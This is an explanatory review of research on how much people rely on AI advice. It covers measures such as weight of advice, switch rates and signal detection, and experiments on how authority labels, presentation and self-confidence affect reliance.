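# What changes how much people rely on AI advice: authority, presentation and confidence in one's own reasoning

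## What reliance is and how researchers measure what changes it

Reliance on AI advice means acting on an AI system's answer or adopting it as one's own. Psychologists have studied for decades how people take advice from one another, and since about 2020 many researchers in human–computer interaction have studied how people take advice from AI systems. People follow these systems to very different degrees. Proposed explanations include how much authority the system seems to have, how its answer is presented, and how confident users are in their own reasoning.

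Suppose a user believes that applications to a government agency close on Monday and asks an assistant to confirm. The assistant answers that, according to the agency's official notice, they close on Friday. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses a similar example to sort the possible reactions. The user can ask to see the notice, object that the date in it is Monday, or accept Friday. Accepting Friday is wise only if it is correct, which the user does not know. The phrase "official notice" suggests that evidence exists, but the assistant has not shown the notice. A user who read the notice yesterday has more reason to object than one who vaguely remembers a date.

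Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 223 dermatologists. It uses Lee and See's standard definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, with items such as "I believe in the system", and reliance by recording what people do with the advice.

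Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores for trust and willingness to rely correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. Among the dermatologists, trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's rating. People also rely on AI to save time, reduce their workload and explore what a system can do, according to Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Someone may also have to use a system they distrust. Survey reports of increased trust in assistants are therefore weak evidence that people follow them more.

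Overreliance is adopting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole overrelies, even if they knew enough to spot it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the case of lawyers who overrelied by filing a court brief with six precedents that a language model had made up. Appropriate reliance is adopting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Researchers have not agreed on how to score it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes, some of which give the same behaviour different names.

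All these definitions require a correct answer, which exists for questions about a deadline or a diagnosis. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. In those cases, "overreliance" in this sense has no clear meaning, however much the advice sways people.

### The judge-advisor experiment

The usual experiment comes from research on human advice. One person, the judge, makes a decision, and an adviser offers an opinion. Küper and colleagues used this design with dermatologists, who each assessed 24 sets of images of skin lesions. For each set, the doctor first moved a slider between 0 (definitely benign) and 100 (definitely malignant) without help. The AI's rating then appeared on a scale beside the doctor's own. In the paper's illustration, the doctor's rating is 70 and the AI's is 83. The doctor could then move the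 slider again or leave it. This gave the researchers a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer for every case, and because they knew the diagnoses, they could mark each as right or wrong.

In a variant of the design, participants see the advice from the start. This seems closer to ordinary use of a chat assistant, since people often ask before they have worked anything out. But without a first answer, researchers cannot tell whether the advice changed anyone's mind. They have to compare groups instead, either one with advice and one without, or two that see the same advice presented differently. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer and four showed the advice from the start; some did both.

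Writing down a first answer may make people cling to it, but that cannot be the whole reason people hold on to their own opinions. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* cites experiments in which people gave advice too little weight even when they received it before they saw the task. Fogliato and colleagues directly compared designs with and without a first answer, using participants who predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and found no clear difference in accuracy. This gives some support for comparing results across the two designs, although similar accuracy does not prove that both groups used the advice in the same way.

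Most of this evidence also comes from people with little at stake, though the dermatologists are an exception. In 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments, the participants were novices at the task, often paid online workers. Seven of the experiments used a simulated AI.

### Turning three answers into a score

For numerical answers, the usual score is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

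Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 140 has moved 40 of the 100 units towards the advice, so their weight of advice is 0.4. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it outright. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found average weights between about a third and a half, depending on how good the adviser sounded.

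The ratio becomes unreliable when the first answer and the advice are very close. A person who guesses 100, sees 101 and ends on 103 gets a meaningless weight of 3. One analysis in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) leaves out cases with a gap of less than five units and limits the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. Küper and colleagues limit them to between −1 and 1, so that a move away from the advice still gets a negative weight. Because of these differences alone, two laboratories could report different averages from identical data.

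An average weight can also hide what individuals do. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* presents evidence that people often keep their original estimate, occasionally move part of the way towards the advice and sometimes adopt it completely. A mean of 0.4 can therefore come from six people who ignored the advice and four who adopted it, even though no individual had a weight near 0.4.

When people choose between options, they cannot move partway toward the advice, so researchers count cases instead. The follow rate, which many papers call the agreement fraction, is the share of cases in which the final answer matches the advice. It is easy to misread because it includes people who would have given that answer anyway. The switch fraction leaves them out. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives its formula as the number of times users switched to the advice, divided by the number of times their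 first answer differed from it.

These two figures can differ so much that the same dermatologists could be called compliant by one and stubborn by the other. If each rating counts only as right or wrong, the counts reported by Küper and colleagues show that the doctor's final answer agreed with the AI's in 3,611 of 5,352 cases, a follow rate of 67%. In nearly all of those cases, the doctor had agreed with the AI from the start. Doctor and AI initially disagreed in 1,953 cases, and the doctor switched to the AI's side in 221 of them, or 11%.

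Neither figure accounts for whether the advice was right. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do, and about ten of the 22 reviewed experiments use them. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switched to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both measures exclude cases in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong.

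| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened | Cases in Küper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | adopted right advice | 139 |
| wrong | right | wrong | rejected right advice (underreliance) | 1,245 |
| right | wrong | right | rejected wrong advice | 487 |
| right | wrong | wrong | adopted wrong advice (overreliance) | 82 |

Relative AI reliance here is 139 out of 1,384, or 10%, and relative self-reliance is 487 out of 569, or 86%. A person who ignores every piece of advice scores 100% on relative self-reliance, so a high score doesn't by itself show skill at catching errors and has to be read alongside relative AI reliance. The doctors adopted right advice in 10% of the cases where it could correct them and wrong advice in 14% of the cases where it could mislead them. By this count they did not distinguish right advice from wrong at all, although on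 the slider they moved very slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong.

As Ibrahim and colleagues argue, this scheme fits conversation with an assistant badly. User and assistant pass a draft or a plan back and forth, so no single decision separates a first answer from a final one. The user may keep one paragraph, drop another and adopt the assistant's framing of the question without noticing. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other measures for these cases, such as how much of the assistant's wording remains in the user's final text, or whether the user reached the goal. In most experiments with clean measurements so far, the AI gives a short answer to a short question.

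### Accepting more advice and choosing it better

A moderator is a feature of the assistant, the user or the situation that changes how strongly advice affects the user's answer. Possible moderators include a specialist's title, a confident tone and users' trust in their own arithmetic. A moderator can work in two ways. A title, for example, might lead people to accept more advice, whether right or wrong. Or it might change their discrimination, which is how well they separate right advice from wrong, regardless of how much they accept overall. A designer who wants to reduce mistakes needs to know which effect occurred.

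Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these effects. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply it to advice by treating the acceptance of right advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. Researchers convert each rate into a z-score, its position on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% about 0.5, 84% about 1 and 31% about −0.5. Discrimination, written d′, is the z-score of the hit rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate. A d′ of 0 means that people accept wrong advice as readily as right advice. The response bias, c, is the average of the two z-scores with its sign reversed, so it is negative when people lean towards accepting advice.

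Suppose users of a plain assistant accept right advice 69% of the time and wrong advice 50% of the time. Their d′ is 0.5 − 0, or 0.5, and their bias is −0.25. After the assistant is given a specialist's title, they accept right advice 84% of the time and wrong advice 69% of the time. A study that tested only right advice would report a success. But d′ is 1 − 0.5, still about 0.5, while the bias has moved to −0.75, so users accept more advice without being better at telling right from wrong. If acceptance of wrong advice had fallen to 31% instead, d′ would have risen to about 1.5 with no change in bias, and the title would have helped users tell right advice from wrong.

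Explanations often seem to make people accept more AI advice without helping them tell right advice from wrong. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against interpreting the gain as a better ability to distinguish the two. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, which again suggests that people accepted more advice, whether right or wrong.

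Whether accepting more advice, right and wrong alike, helps users depends on how often the advice is right. The earlier example of the assistant with a title can be applied to 100 yes-or-no questions on which user and assistant disagree, so that one of them must be right. If the assistant is right on 80 of these, users of the plain version get about 65 correct answers and users of the titled version about 73. If it is right on only 30, the title lowers the number of correct answers from about 56 to 47. The two versions break even when the assistant is right in about 56% of the disagreements. The users are the same in each case, so the title's effect changes only because the quality of the advice does.

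Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right in 77% of all cases. People disagreed with it in about a third of cases, and it was right in roughly 62% of those, a lower share because people and AI tend to agree on easy questions. People adopted the AI's advice in 34% of the disagreements in which it was right, and rejected it in 80% of those in which it was wrong. By these figures, they ended up right in about half of the disagreements, compared with about 62% if they had always followed the AI.

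So a high follow rate isn't a problem in itself when the advice is usually right, and a low rate doesn't show that people are thinking carefully. Telling good advice from bad would work better than following all of it, but the people in these datasets had little ability to do so, and their reluctance to switch hurt their accuracy more than it helped.

Someone who follows an adviser that is right nine times in ten is deciding sensibly even when the advice turns out to be wrong, but the usual scoring counts that as overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definition on similar grounds in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability of following the AI when the person and the AI disagree, and overreliance as doing so more often than an ideally rational decision-maker would with the same information.

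They then split people's losses into two parts. They compute the score an ideal decision-maker would get, and the score it would get if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did but could choose the best occasions. The difference between these two scores is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. The difference between the second score and the participants' actual score is the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

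Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations did not help because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to "trust the AI less" would have barely helped. Overreliance is still commonly defined as adopting wrong advice, and this definition does no harm as long as it describes an outcome and is not taken to show that the user judged badly.

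### How much weight advice deserves

For numerical estimates there is a more exact standard. Assume that a person's estimate and the adviser's scatter independently around the truth, and that neither is consistently too high or too low. If the person gives the advice a weight of w and his or her own estimate the rest, the variance of the final error is (1 − w)² times the person's own error variance plus w² times the adviser's. This sum is smallest when

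weight on advice = own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

Bednarik and Schultze (2015) work out this standard for the judge-advisor experiment. If the judge's and the advisor's errors both have a standard deviation of 10, both variances are 100. The best weight for the advice is 100/200, or 0.5, and the standard deviation of the combined estimate drops to about 7. Two equally good opinions are therefore worth averaging, but most people give their own more than half the weight.

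People do not know these variances, so they act on what they believe about them. A person who believes that their own standard deviation is only 5 should give the advice a weight of 25/125, or 0.2. A person who instead believes that the adviser's standard deviation is only 5 should give the advice a weight of 100/125, or 0.8. An authority cue, such as a title, a specialist label or a stated accuracy, lowers the error that people expect from the adviser. Expressed certainty, which is how sure an answer sounds, may lower the error they expect in that one answer. Self-belief affects the error that people expect from themselves, either as self-assessed ability at a kind of task or as confidence in the answer they just gave.

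Mistaken beliefs about who is more accurate make the final estimate worse, and overrating oneself does more harm the better the adviser is. If both standard deviations are in fact 10, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on the advice are equally poor. Either gives a final standard deviation of about 8.2, which is better than ignoring the advice but worse than the 7.1 that the best weight would give. If the adviser's standard deviation is really 5, a self-confident person who gives the advice a weight of 0.2 ends up at 8.1, when the best weight would give 4.5.

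In the formula, the weight of advice depends only on the ratio of the two variances, so a weight of 0.2 could reflect high confidence in one's own judgment or low confidence in the assistant's. To tell these apart, researchers have to change one belief while holding the other fixed, or ask people about both.

People can give advice too little weight even when they know how accurate the adviser is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 participants judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and state how confident they were. Participants then saw the judgement and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers and answered again. Some advisers were more accurate than the participant, some were less accurate, and others differed in how confident they were or in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Participants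 adjusted to these differences but still gave their own judgement too much weight, which hurt their performance most with the better advisers. The bias persisted in the second experiment, where the researchers told participants how accurate and confident they and the adviser had been. So part of what looks like too much faith in one's own judgement may be a habit of combining opinions badly, which better information about the adviser would not correct.

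The benchmark's assumptions don't always hold. The most doubtful one with AI systems is that the user's and the assistant's errors are independent. If the user got an idea from the same web pages that the assistant learned from, their errors overlap and averaging cancels less of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, averaging two estimates that each have a standard deviation of 10 gives a standard deviation of about 8.7, compared with 7.1 if the errors were independent. Constant bias can also remain after averaging. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) divide an estimate into the truth, random error and a constant bias, and averaging reliably reduces only the random error. If an adviser is always 20 too high, giving the advice half the weight adds a bias of 10 to the final estimate.

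Assigning each adviser a single error variance is a simplification, since the same assistant can be dependable on grammar and poor on last week's deadlines. Bednarik and Schultze show that plain averaging can beat an attempt to weight by ability when people have only a vague idea of who is better. Many answers cannot be meaningfully averaged. If the user thinks a deadline is Monday and the assistant answers Friday, averaging them to Wednesday is not useful, and the user has to pick the likelier day or find the notice.

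### The problem of planted errors

Accurate AI systems rarely give wrong advice, so researchers introduce errors deliberately to see how people respond to them. Küper and colleagues made the AI misclassify 5 randomly chosen cases out of 24 and told the dermatologists that it was about 80% accurate.

Whether AI advice improves overall accuracy in an experiment depends partly on how many errors the researchers choose to plant. AI support raised the doctors' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on cases with right advice and lowered it by about 7 on cases with wrong advice. Because the advice was wrong in 21% of cases, the experiment found an overall gain of about 1 point. If the doctors had reacted in the same way to an AI that was wrong in 5% of cases, the gain would have been about 2.5 points. With errors in 40% of cases, their accuracy would have fallen by about 1 point.

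The same arithmetic applies to overreliance. If users adopt 60% of the wrong advice they see, and half of the advice in an experiment is wrong, they will adopt a wrong answer in 30% of all cases. If the assistant errs only 4% of the time, they will do so in 2.4% of cases. The experiment can therefore estimate how often users adopt wrong advice when they see it, but not how often they adopt wrong answers in daily life, because that also depends on how often the assistant errs.

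Even the 60% may not carry over, because frequent errors give people reason to be wary, and they may stop looking after weeks without seeing one. Real errors also tend to fall on questions that people find hard. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, when an AI contradicted a person who was right, a second person working without AI gave the right answer only 47% of the time. Errors planted at random fall on easy questions as well, where users have a better chance of catching them.

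Differences between groups are more trustworthy than overall rates of reliance. If researchers randomly assign people to an assistant with or without a title, and plant the same errors in both assistants' answers, the difference between the groups is due to the title. The size of that difference may still depend on the error rate and on whether people learned, within a dozen questions, that the assistant makes mistakes.

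## Experiments that vary who the advice is said to come from

To isolate the effect of authority, an experimenter can keep the advice word for word the same and change only how its source is described. If readers follow a paragraph attributed to "a registered nurse" more often than the same paragraph attributed to "ChatGPT", the label caused the difference. Experiments comparing AI with human sources go back about twenty years, and their results appear to conflict. Some find that people prefer the human source, others find that they prefer the machine, and several recent ones find no clear difference.

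### Why the source should matter

According to source-credibility theory, which comes from persuasion research, people judge a source by its competence and its benevolence, meaning roughly whether it is honest and well-intentioned. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) explain in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* that people infer competence from markers such as credentials, job titles and institutions. This is a sensible shortcut when advice is hard to check. A patient cannot rerun a clinical trial but can see that the speaker is a nurse. Giving the nurse's advice more weight is correct as long as nurses do make smaller errors.

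People also use an adviser's title in place of a track record. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) reviews older work on human advisers, who had to give many pieces of good advice to build a good reputation but could lose it after only a couple of bad ones. First-time users have no track record to judge by, so a title should matter most at the start. Nearly all the experiments below measure that first encounter.

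People's general beliefs about computers also affect how they respond to advice from a machine. One is the machine heuristic, the belief that computers are objective and driven by data, which should make an AI label persuasive. But people also tend to judge a machine's mistake more harshly than the same mistake by a person. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues called the resulting reluctance to use algorithms "algorithm aversion". In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported the opposite, a preference for advice from algorithms, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Theory therefore doesn't predict whether an AI label will make people rely on advice more or less.

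Experimenters vary different things when they vary the "source" of advice. Labelling the adviser only as an AI or a human leaves participants to guess how skilled it is, whereas a specialist label such as "AI nurse" suggests competence in one field. A stated accuracy, such as "right in 80% of cases", quantifies that competence. Other experiments present only an AI's verdict of true or false, to see how far people will change their judgments without an explanation.

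### The baseline from human advisers

Bailey and colleagues sorted the 346 effects in their meta-analysis by how the experimenters had described the adviser. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser was described unfavourably, for example as a novice, and 37% when the description was neutral, often just another participant. They moved 48% of the way when the description was favourable, which included experts and averages of several earlier participants' estimates. Once the analysis took these descriptions into account, no other feature of the people or the task predicted how far participants moved towards the advice overall.

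If people followed the averaging formula, we could infer from these weights how accurate they expect an adviser to be. A weight of 48% would mean they expect the adviser's error variance to be about 1.1 times their own, so they consider even a favourably described adviser only about as accurate as themselves. Weights of 37% and 32% would mean they expect variances 1.7 and 2.1 times their own. People probably think a little better of their advisers than this, since they tend to underweight advice even when they know how accurate it is.

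The difference between 37% and 48% is uncertain because it comes mostly from comparing different experiments, which may also have asked different kinds of question. Among neutrally described advisers, people moved 35% of the way towards the advice on questions with one correct answer and 55% on forecasts and matters of opinion, a larger difference than the one between descriptions. Correcting for unpublished studies also lowers the figure for good advisers to 41%, compared with 36% for neutral ones, though a separate test found no clear sign that such studies were missing.

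Bailey and colleagues left the actual accuracy of the advice out of their combined analysis because only 35% of the effects came with usable information about it. They therefore could not establish whether people were right to give the descriptions as much weight as they did.

### The same advice from a person or an AI

Landrum and colleagues ran their experiment in July 2025 with 1,502 American adults. Each participant read three conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice: whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze her eggs. For a third of the participants, the advice came from "Nurse Dobson", a registered nurse answering through a patient portal. For the others, it came from an "AI nurse" or from ChatGPT. Participants rated how credible the advice was and whether the patient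 should take it.

In the cholesterol and chest-pain cases, advice attributed to a nurse scored 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. On whether the patient should take the advice, the scores were 3.36, 3.20 and 3.22 out of 4, in the same order. The human label raised both scores slightly. The source accounted for about 3% of the variation in credibility and 1% of the variation in whether to take the advice. These figures exclude everyone who could not say who the adviser was, so they describe only people who had noticed the label.

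Participants' views on taking the advice depended more on what it recommended than on who it was said to come from. Half of them read recommendations that fit common sense, such as going to the emergency room at once. The other half read accurate recommendations that went against it, such as treating the chest discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated the counterintuitive advice 0.28 points lower on whether to take it, while the gap between human and AI sources was about 0.15. Attributing advice to the nurse made no more difference when the advice was counterintuitive, even though a credential would be most useful to a patient in that case.

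Landrum and colleagues used the egg-freezing case to test the machine heuristic directly. They wrote neutral, conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning versions of the advice and expected people to see less political bias when it was attributed to an AI. They found no such difference, but the median participant saw no bias in any version, so there was little perceived bias for an AI label to reduce.

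Participants in that experiment judged advice given to somebody else, whereas *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people changed their own minds. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it and then rated their support again. Few people hold firm views on the policies used, which included paying college athletes and researching ways to engineer the climate. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants were told that the author was "an expert AI model", others that it was a human policy expert, and a third group was told nothing about the author.

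Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance, and results were almost identical with the AI label and with no label. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the small difference. A modest effect is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the AI label compared with the human label runs from 2.9 points less persuasion to 0.8 points more. The AI label could therefore have reduced the average shift by up to 30%. Among older participants, support rose about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human label.

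Gallegos and colleagues had GPT-4o write messages that argued from evidence and cited expert endorsement. Every group therefore saw authority cues in the text itself, regardless of the label, which may have weakened the labels' effect.

*Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested advice that was just a number, without any text. Just before the 2024 Olympics, 273 people, mostly recruited through sports clubs and mailing lists, estimated the chance that a named team would win each of up to 24 matches in football, handball or field hockey. They saw no advice for some matches and a probability from "an expert" or "an AI" for others. The researchers had set these probabilities themselves, a little above or below a realistic value derived from betting odds.

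The high and low numbers were about 15 percentage points apart on average, and participants' estimates differed by 4.75 points depending on which one they saw. This corresponds to a weight of advice of roughly 0.32, close to what Bailey and colleagues found for human advisers. The AI's numbers moved estimates by about 5.4 points and the expert's by about 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.156). Participants were slightly more confident in their estimates after seeing an AI number, by 0.1 points on a six-point scale.

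When the researchers asked afterwards which source had helped most, 29% named the expert, 17% the AI and 51% neither. These answers were a poor guide to whose advice people had used. Those who answered "neither" had still moved 2.7 points with the numbers, and those who named the expert had followed the two sources about equally.

### Specialist labels for an AI

Developers can easily call an AI assistant a nurse, a lawyer or a tutor. Landrum and colleagues described their AI nurse as a system custom-trained on medical data and ChatGPT as a general tool not built for clinical use. Participants rated the two about equally competent (4.8 and 4.9 out of 7, against 5.6 for the human nurse) and were equally willing to see the patient take their advice.

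Several things could explain this. ChatGPT already had a reputation, whereas nobody had heard of the AI nurse. Many people may also assume that a general assistant already knows medicine. And each participant saw only one source, so nobody had reason to compare the specialist with ChatGPT. A menu that listed "general assistant" next to "medical assistant" might produce a larger effect.

People may also respond in opposite ways that the average doesn't show. Landrum and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". Those who agreed more strongly rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but did not rate ChatGPT any higher. The researchers suggest that a medical AI appeals to such people because it offers expertise from outside the medical profession. This correlation accounts for only 3% of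 the variation in ratings, and the analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

### Bare verdicts

Sergeeva and colleagues tested how much people would change their judgments based only on an AI's assessment. They asked 300 Americans to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). A simulated fact-checking system then assessed each statement, and participants rated it again. One group saw only a sentence saying that, based on the system's data, the statement was likely true or likely false. The system gave the wrong assessment for half of the statements.

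Depending on the statement, 43% to 67% of that group moved towards the verdict, and 12% to 35% switched sides on the scale or took a side for the first time. Explanations that were vague or irrelevant, or that supported the opposite conclusion, worked about as well as no explanation.

Sergeeva and colleagues attribute this to an "authority effect", but the experiment can't show that AI's authority was responsible, because no group got the same verdict from a person and no group rated the statements twice without advice. People also move their estimates more than a third of the way toward advice from a person they know nothing in particular about, so an anonymous stranger's "probably false" might have had much the same effect. The experiment does show that an AI can influence many people on questions where they hold weak opinions, even without a title or a reason.

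### What the pooled studies add

Researchers have tried to reconcile findings of aversion and appreciation in two large meta-analyses. Both express preferences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It is positive when people favour the AI and negative when they favour the human. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated each kind of decision on whether people would see AI as more capable than humans at it, and on whether it called for attention to the individual. People favoured AI where it seemed more capable and individual attention was unnecessary (d = 0.27), and favoured humans in all other cases (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan's summary of the work, people preferred AI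 for forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting, for example. Combinations of ratings that included how analytical or emotional a task was did not reliably predict a preference for AI.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects and found a mild overall preference for humans (d = −0.21). This preference weakened from −0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. Results vary so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a strong preference for humans to a strong preference for AI. The newest studies date from 2023 in this analysis and from 2022 in the one by Qin and colleagues, so both provide little evidence about people who have used capable assistants for years.

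People's preference between AI and human advice also depends on the human's expertise. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, people preferred human experts to AI (d = −0.27) but showed no preference between AI and humans who were not experts (d = 0.01). A description of a label experiment is therefore incomplete if it says only that the advice was labelled "AI" or "human". People may prefer a nurse's advice to a chatbot's but have no preference between a chatbot's and a neighbour's, and neither result shows a general attitude to machines.

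The same data give some indirect evidence on accuracy. People favoured humans most when the AI performed worse than the human (d = −0.53), less when the two performed equally well (−0.23), and showed no measurable preference either way when the AI performed better (−0.11). These are again comparisons between different studies, and only 35 effects involved an AI that outperformed the human.

A stated accuracy ought to be the most useful authority cue, because a user can calculate from it whether to follow the advice. Suppose a user is 70% sure of a yes-or-no answer and the assistant disagrees. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the user's, the chance that the user is right and the assistant wrong is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the chance of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Because the two disagree, one of these must be the case, so the probability that the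 assistant is right is 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, and the user should switch. If the assistant is right only 60% of the time, that probability falls to 39%, and the user should keep their answer. In general, the user should switch whenever the assistant's accuracy is higher than the user's own confidence.

A truthful accuracy figure could therefore help people decide when to follow advice, as long as they are less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. A title gives them no number to compare with their confidence. But the results of Zonca and colleagues suggest that people may not use the number well even when they have it.

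### Do labels change ratings more than actions?

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which offers a different explanation for the conflicting results. The meta-analysis separates bystanders, who evaluate advice without acting on it, from decision-makers, who have to accept or reject it. Decision-makers preferred human advice, while bystanders rated human and AI content about equally. The preference for humans weakened when the decision felt distant or had little personal relevance.

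This explanation fits the recent experiments badly. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) reports four more, with 3,308 Americans, on advice about social and personal problems.

| Experiment | What participants judged or did | Human label compared with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Landrum and colleagues | said whether a fictional patient should take the advice | about 0.15 points higher out of 4 |
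| Böhm and colleagues | stated their own intention to follow the advice | no clear difference |
| Gallegos and colleagues | changed their own support for a policy | 1.0 point more out of 100, compatible with chance |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | made their own estimate after seeing the advice | 1.3 points less movement, compatible with chance |

The results contradict the bystander explanation, which predicts that the human label would make no difference to the bystanders in the first row and would help in the other three. Instead, the label made a difference in the first row and didn't help in the others. Low stakes don't explain the last two results well. Participants lost nothing by making a bad forecast or giving a hasty opinion on drug imports, but they had no more at stake in a fictional patient's chest pain, where the label did make a difference.

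Within single experiments, labelling advice as human or AI tends to affect how people rate the source more than how much they rely on the advice. In an experiment by Landrum and colleagues, participants rated the human nurse's competence more than half a standard deviation above the AI nurse's, but the source hardly affected whether they thought the patient should take the advice. Böhm and colleagues found that people rated an author as less competent when they knew it was an AI, but they didn't rate the content lower and were just as willing to follow it. In the Olympics study, more people called the expert helpful than the AI, but the expert's numbers influenced them no more than the AI's did.

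The pooled studies do not support a general rule that labels affect ratings but not behaviour. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the preference for humans was −0.14 for behavioural outcomes and −0.23 for other outcomes, a gap that chance could explain. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was weaker in behaviour than in attitudes, which suggests that people favour humans somewhat more when they act. A safer, narrower conclusion is that asking people what they think of an AI adviser exaggerates how much its label changes their use of a particular piece of advice.

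People's beliefs about the adviser's accuracy probably explain more. A label should change reliance if it changes how much error people expect, and not otherwise. This fits the human baseline, where the descriptions were directly about quality. It also fits the equal standing of the AI nurse and ChatGPT, which participants thought equally competent, and the disappearance of AI aversion when the human is not an expert. People may expect "an expert" and "an AI" to be about equally good at forecasting handball.

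The results of Böhm and colleagues don't fit this account well, because rated competence fell but the intention to follow the advice did not. Perhaps people who can read the advice judge it mostly on whether it makes sense to them, and rely on the source when they can't judge it that way. That would also explain why common sense mattered more than the nurse's title in decisions about whether to take the advice. This is a guess, since none of these experiments varied how easily people could evaluate the advice for themselves.

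### Wrong answers under an expert's name

To test whether a credential makes people accept more errors, an experiment has to attach different labels to the same wrong answers. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, using answers from GPT-3, a much weaker model than current ones. They took patients' questions from an online health platform where doctors reply, had GPT-3 answer them, and asked four physicians to rate its answers. They selected 30 accurate and 30 inaccurate answers from GPT-3, along with 30 written by doctors.

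Without labels, people could hardly tell accurate AI answers, inaccurate AI answers and doctors' answers apart. Ninety-six participants imagined themselves as the patient and rated how likely they were to follow each answer. The average ratings were 4.00 out of 5 for accurate AI answers, 3.85 for inaccurate ones and 3.68 for the doctors' answers, with no reliable differences between them.

Another 100 participants were told at the start that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. These labels had little effect on most ratings, but the "doctor" label increased trust in the accurate AI answers without measurably affecting trust in the inaccurate ones. Taken at face value, the label helped people distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

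There are good reasons to doubt that reading. Only about 33 people saw each label. The effect was clear for accurate answers and unclear for inaccurate ones, but this does not establish that the two effects differ, and the researchers do not report a direct test of the difference. In addition, the improvement appeared in ratings of trust but not in what people said they would do.

It is also hard to see how labeling the source an expert could help. The same label on every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong, so it could help only by changing how carefully people read. It might well make them read less carefully, since people who trust an expert may not check the answers.

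None of these experiments measured how many wrong answers people adopt from the same AI with and without a credential. Landrum and colleagues used only accurate advice, the policy messages had no correct answer, and Sergeeva and colleagues included deliberate errors but did not vary the source. The claim that an "AI doctor" persona leads people to accept more bad medical advice is therefore still an extrapolation, mainly from findings about human advisers.

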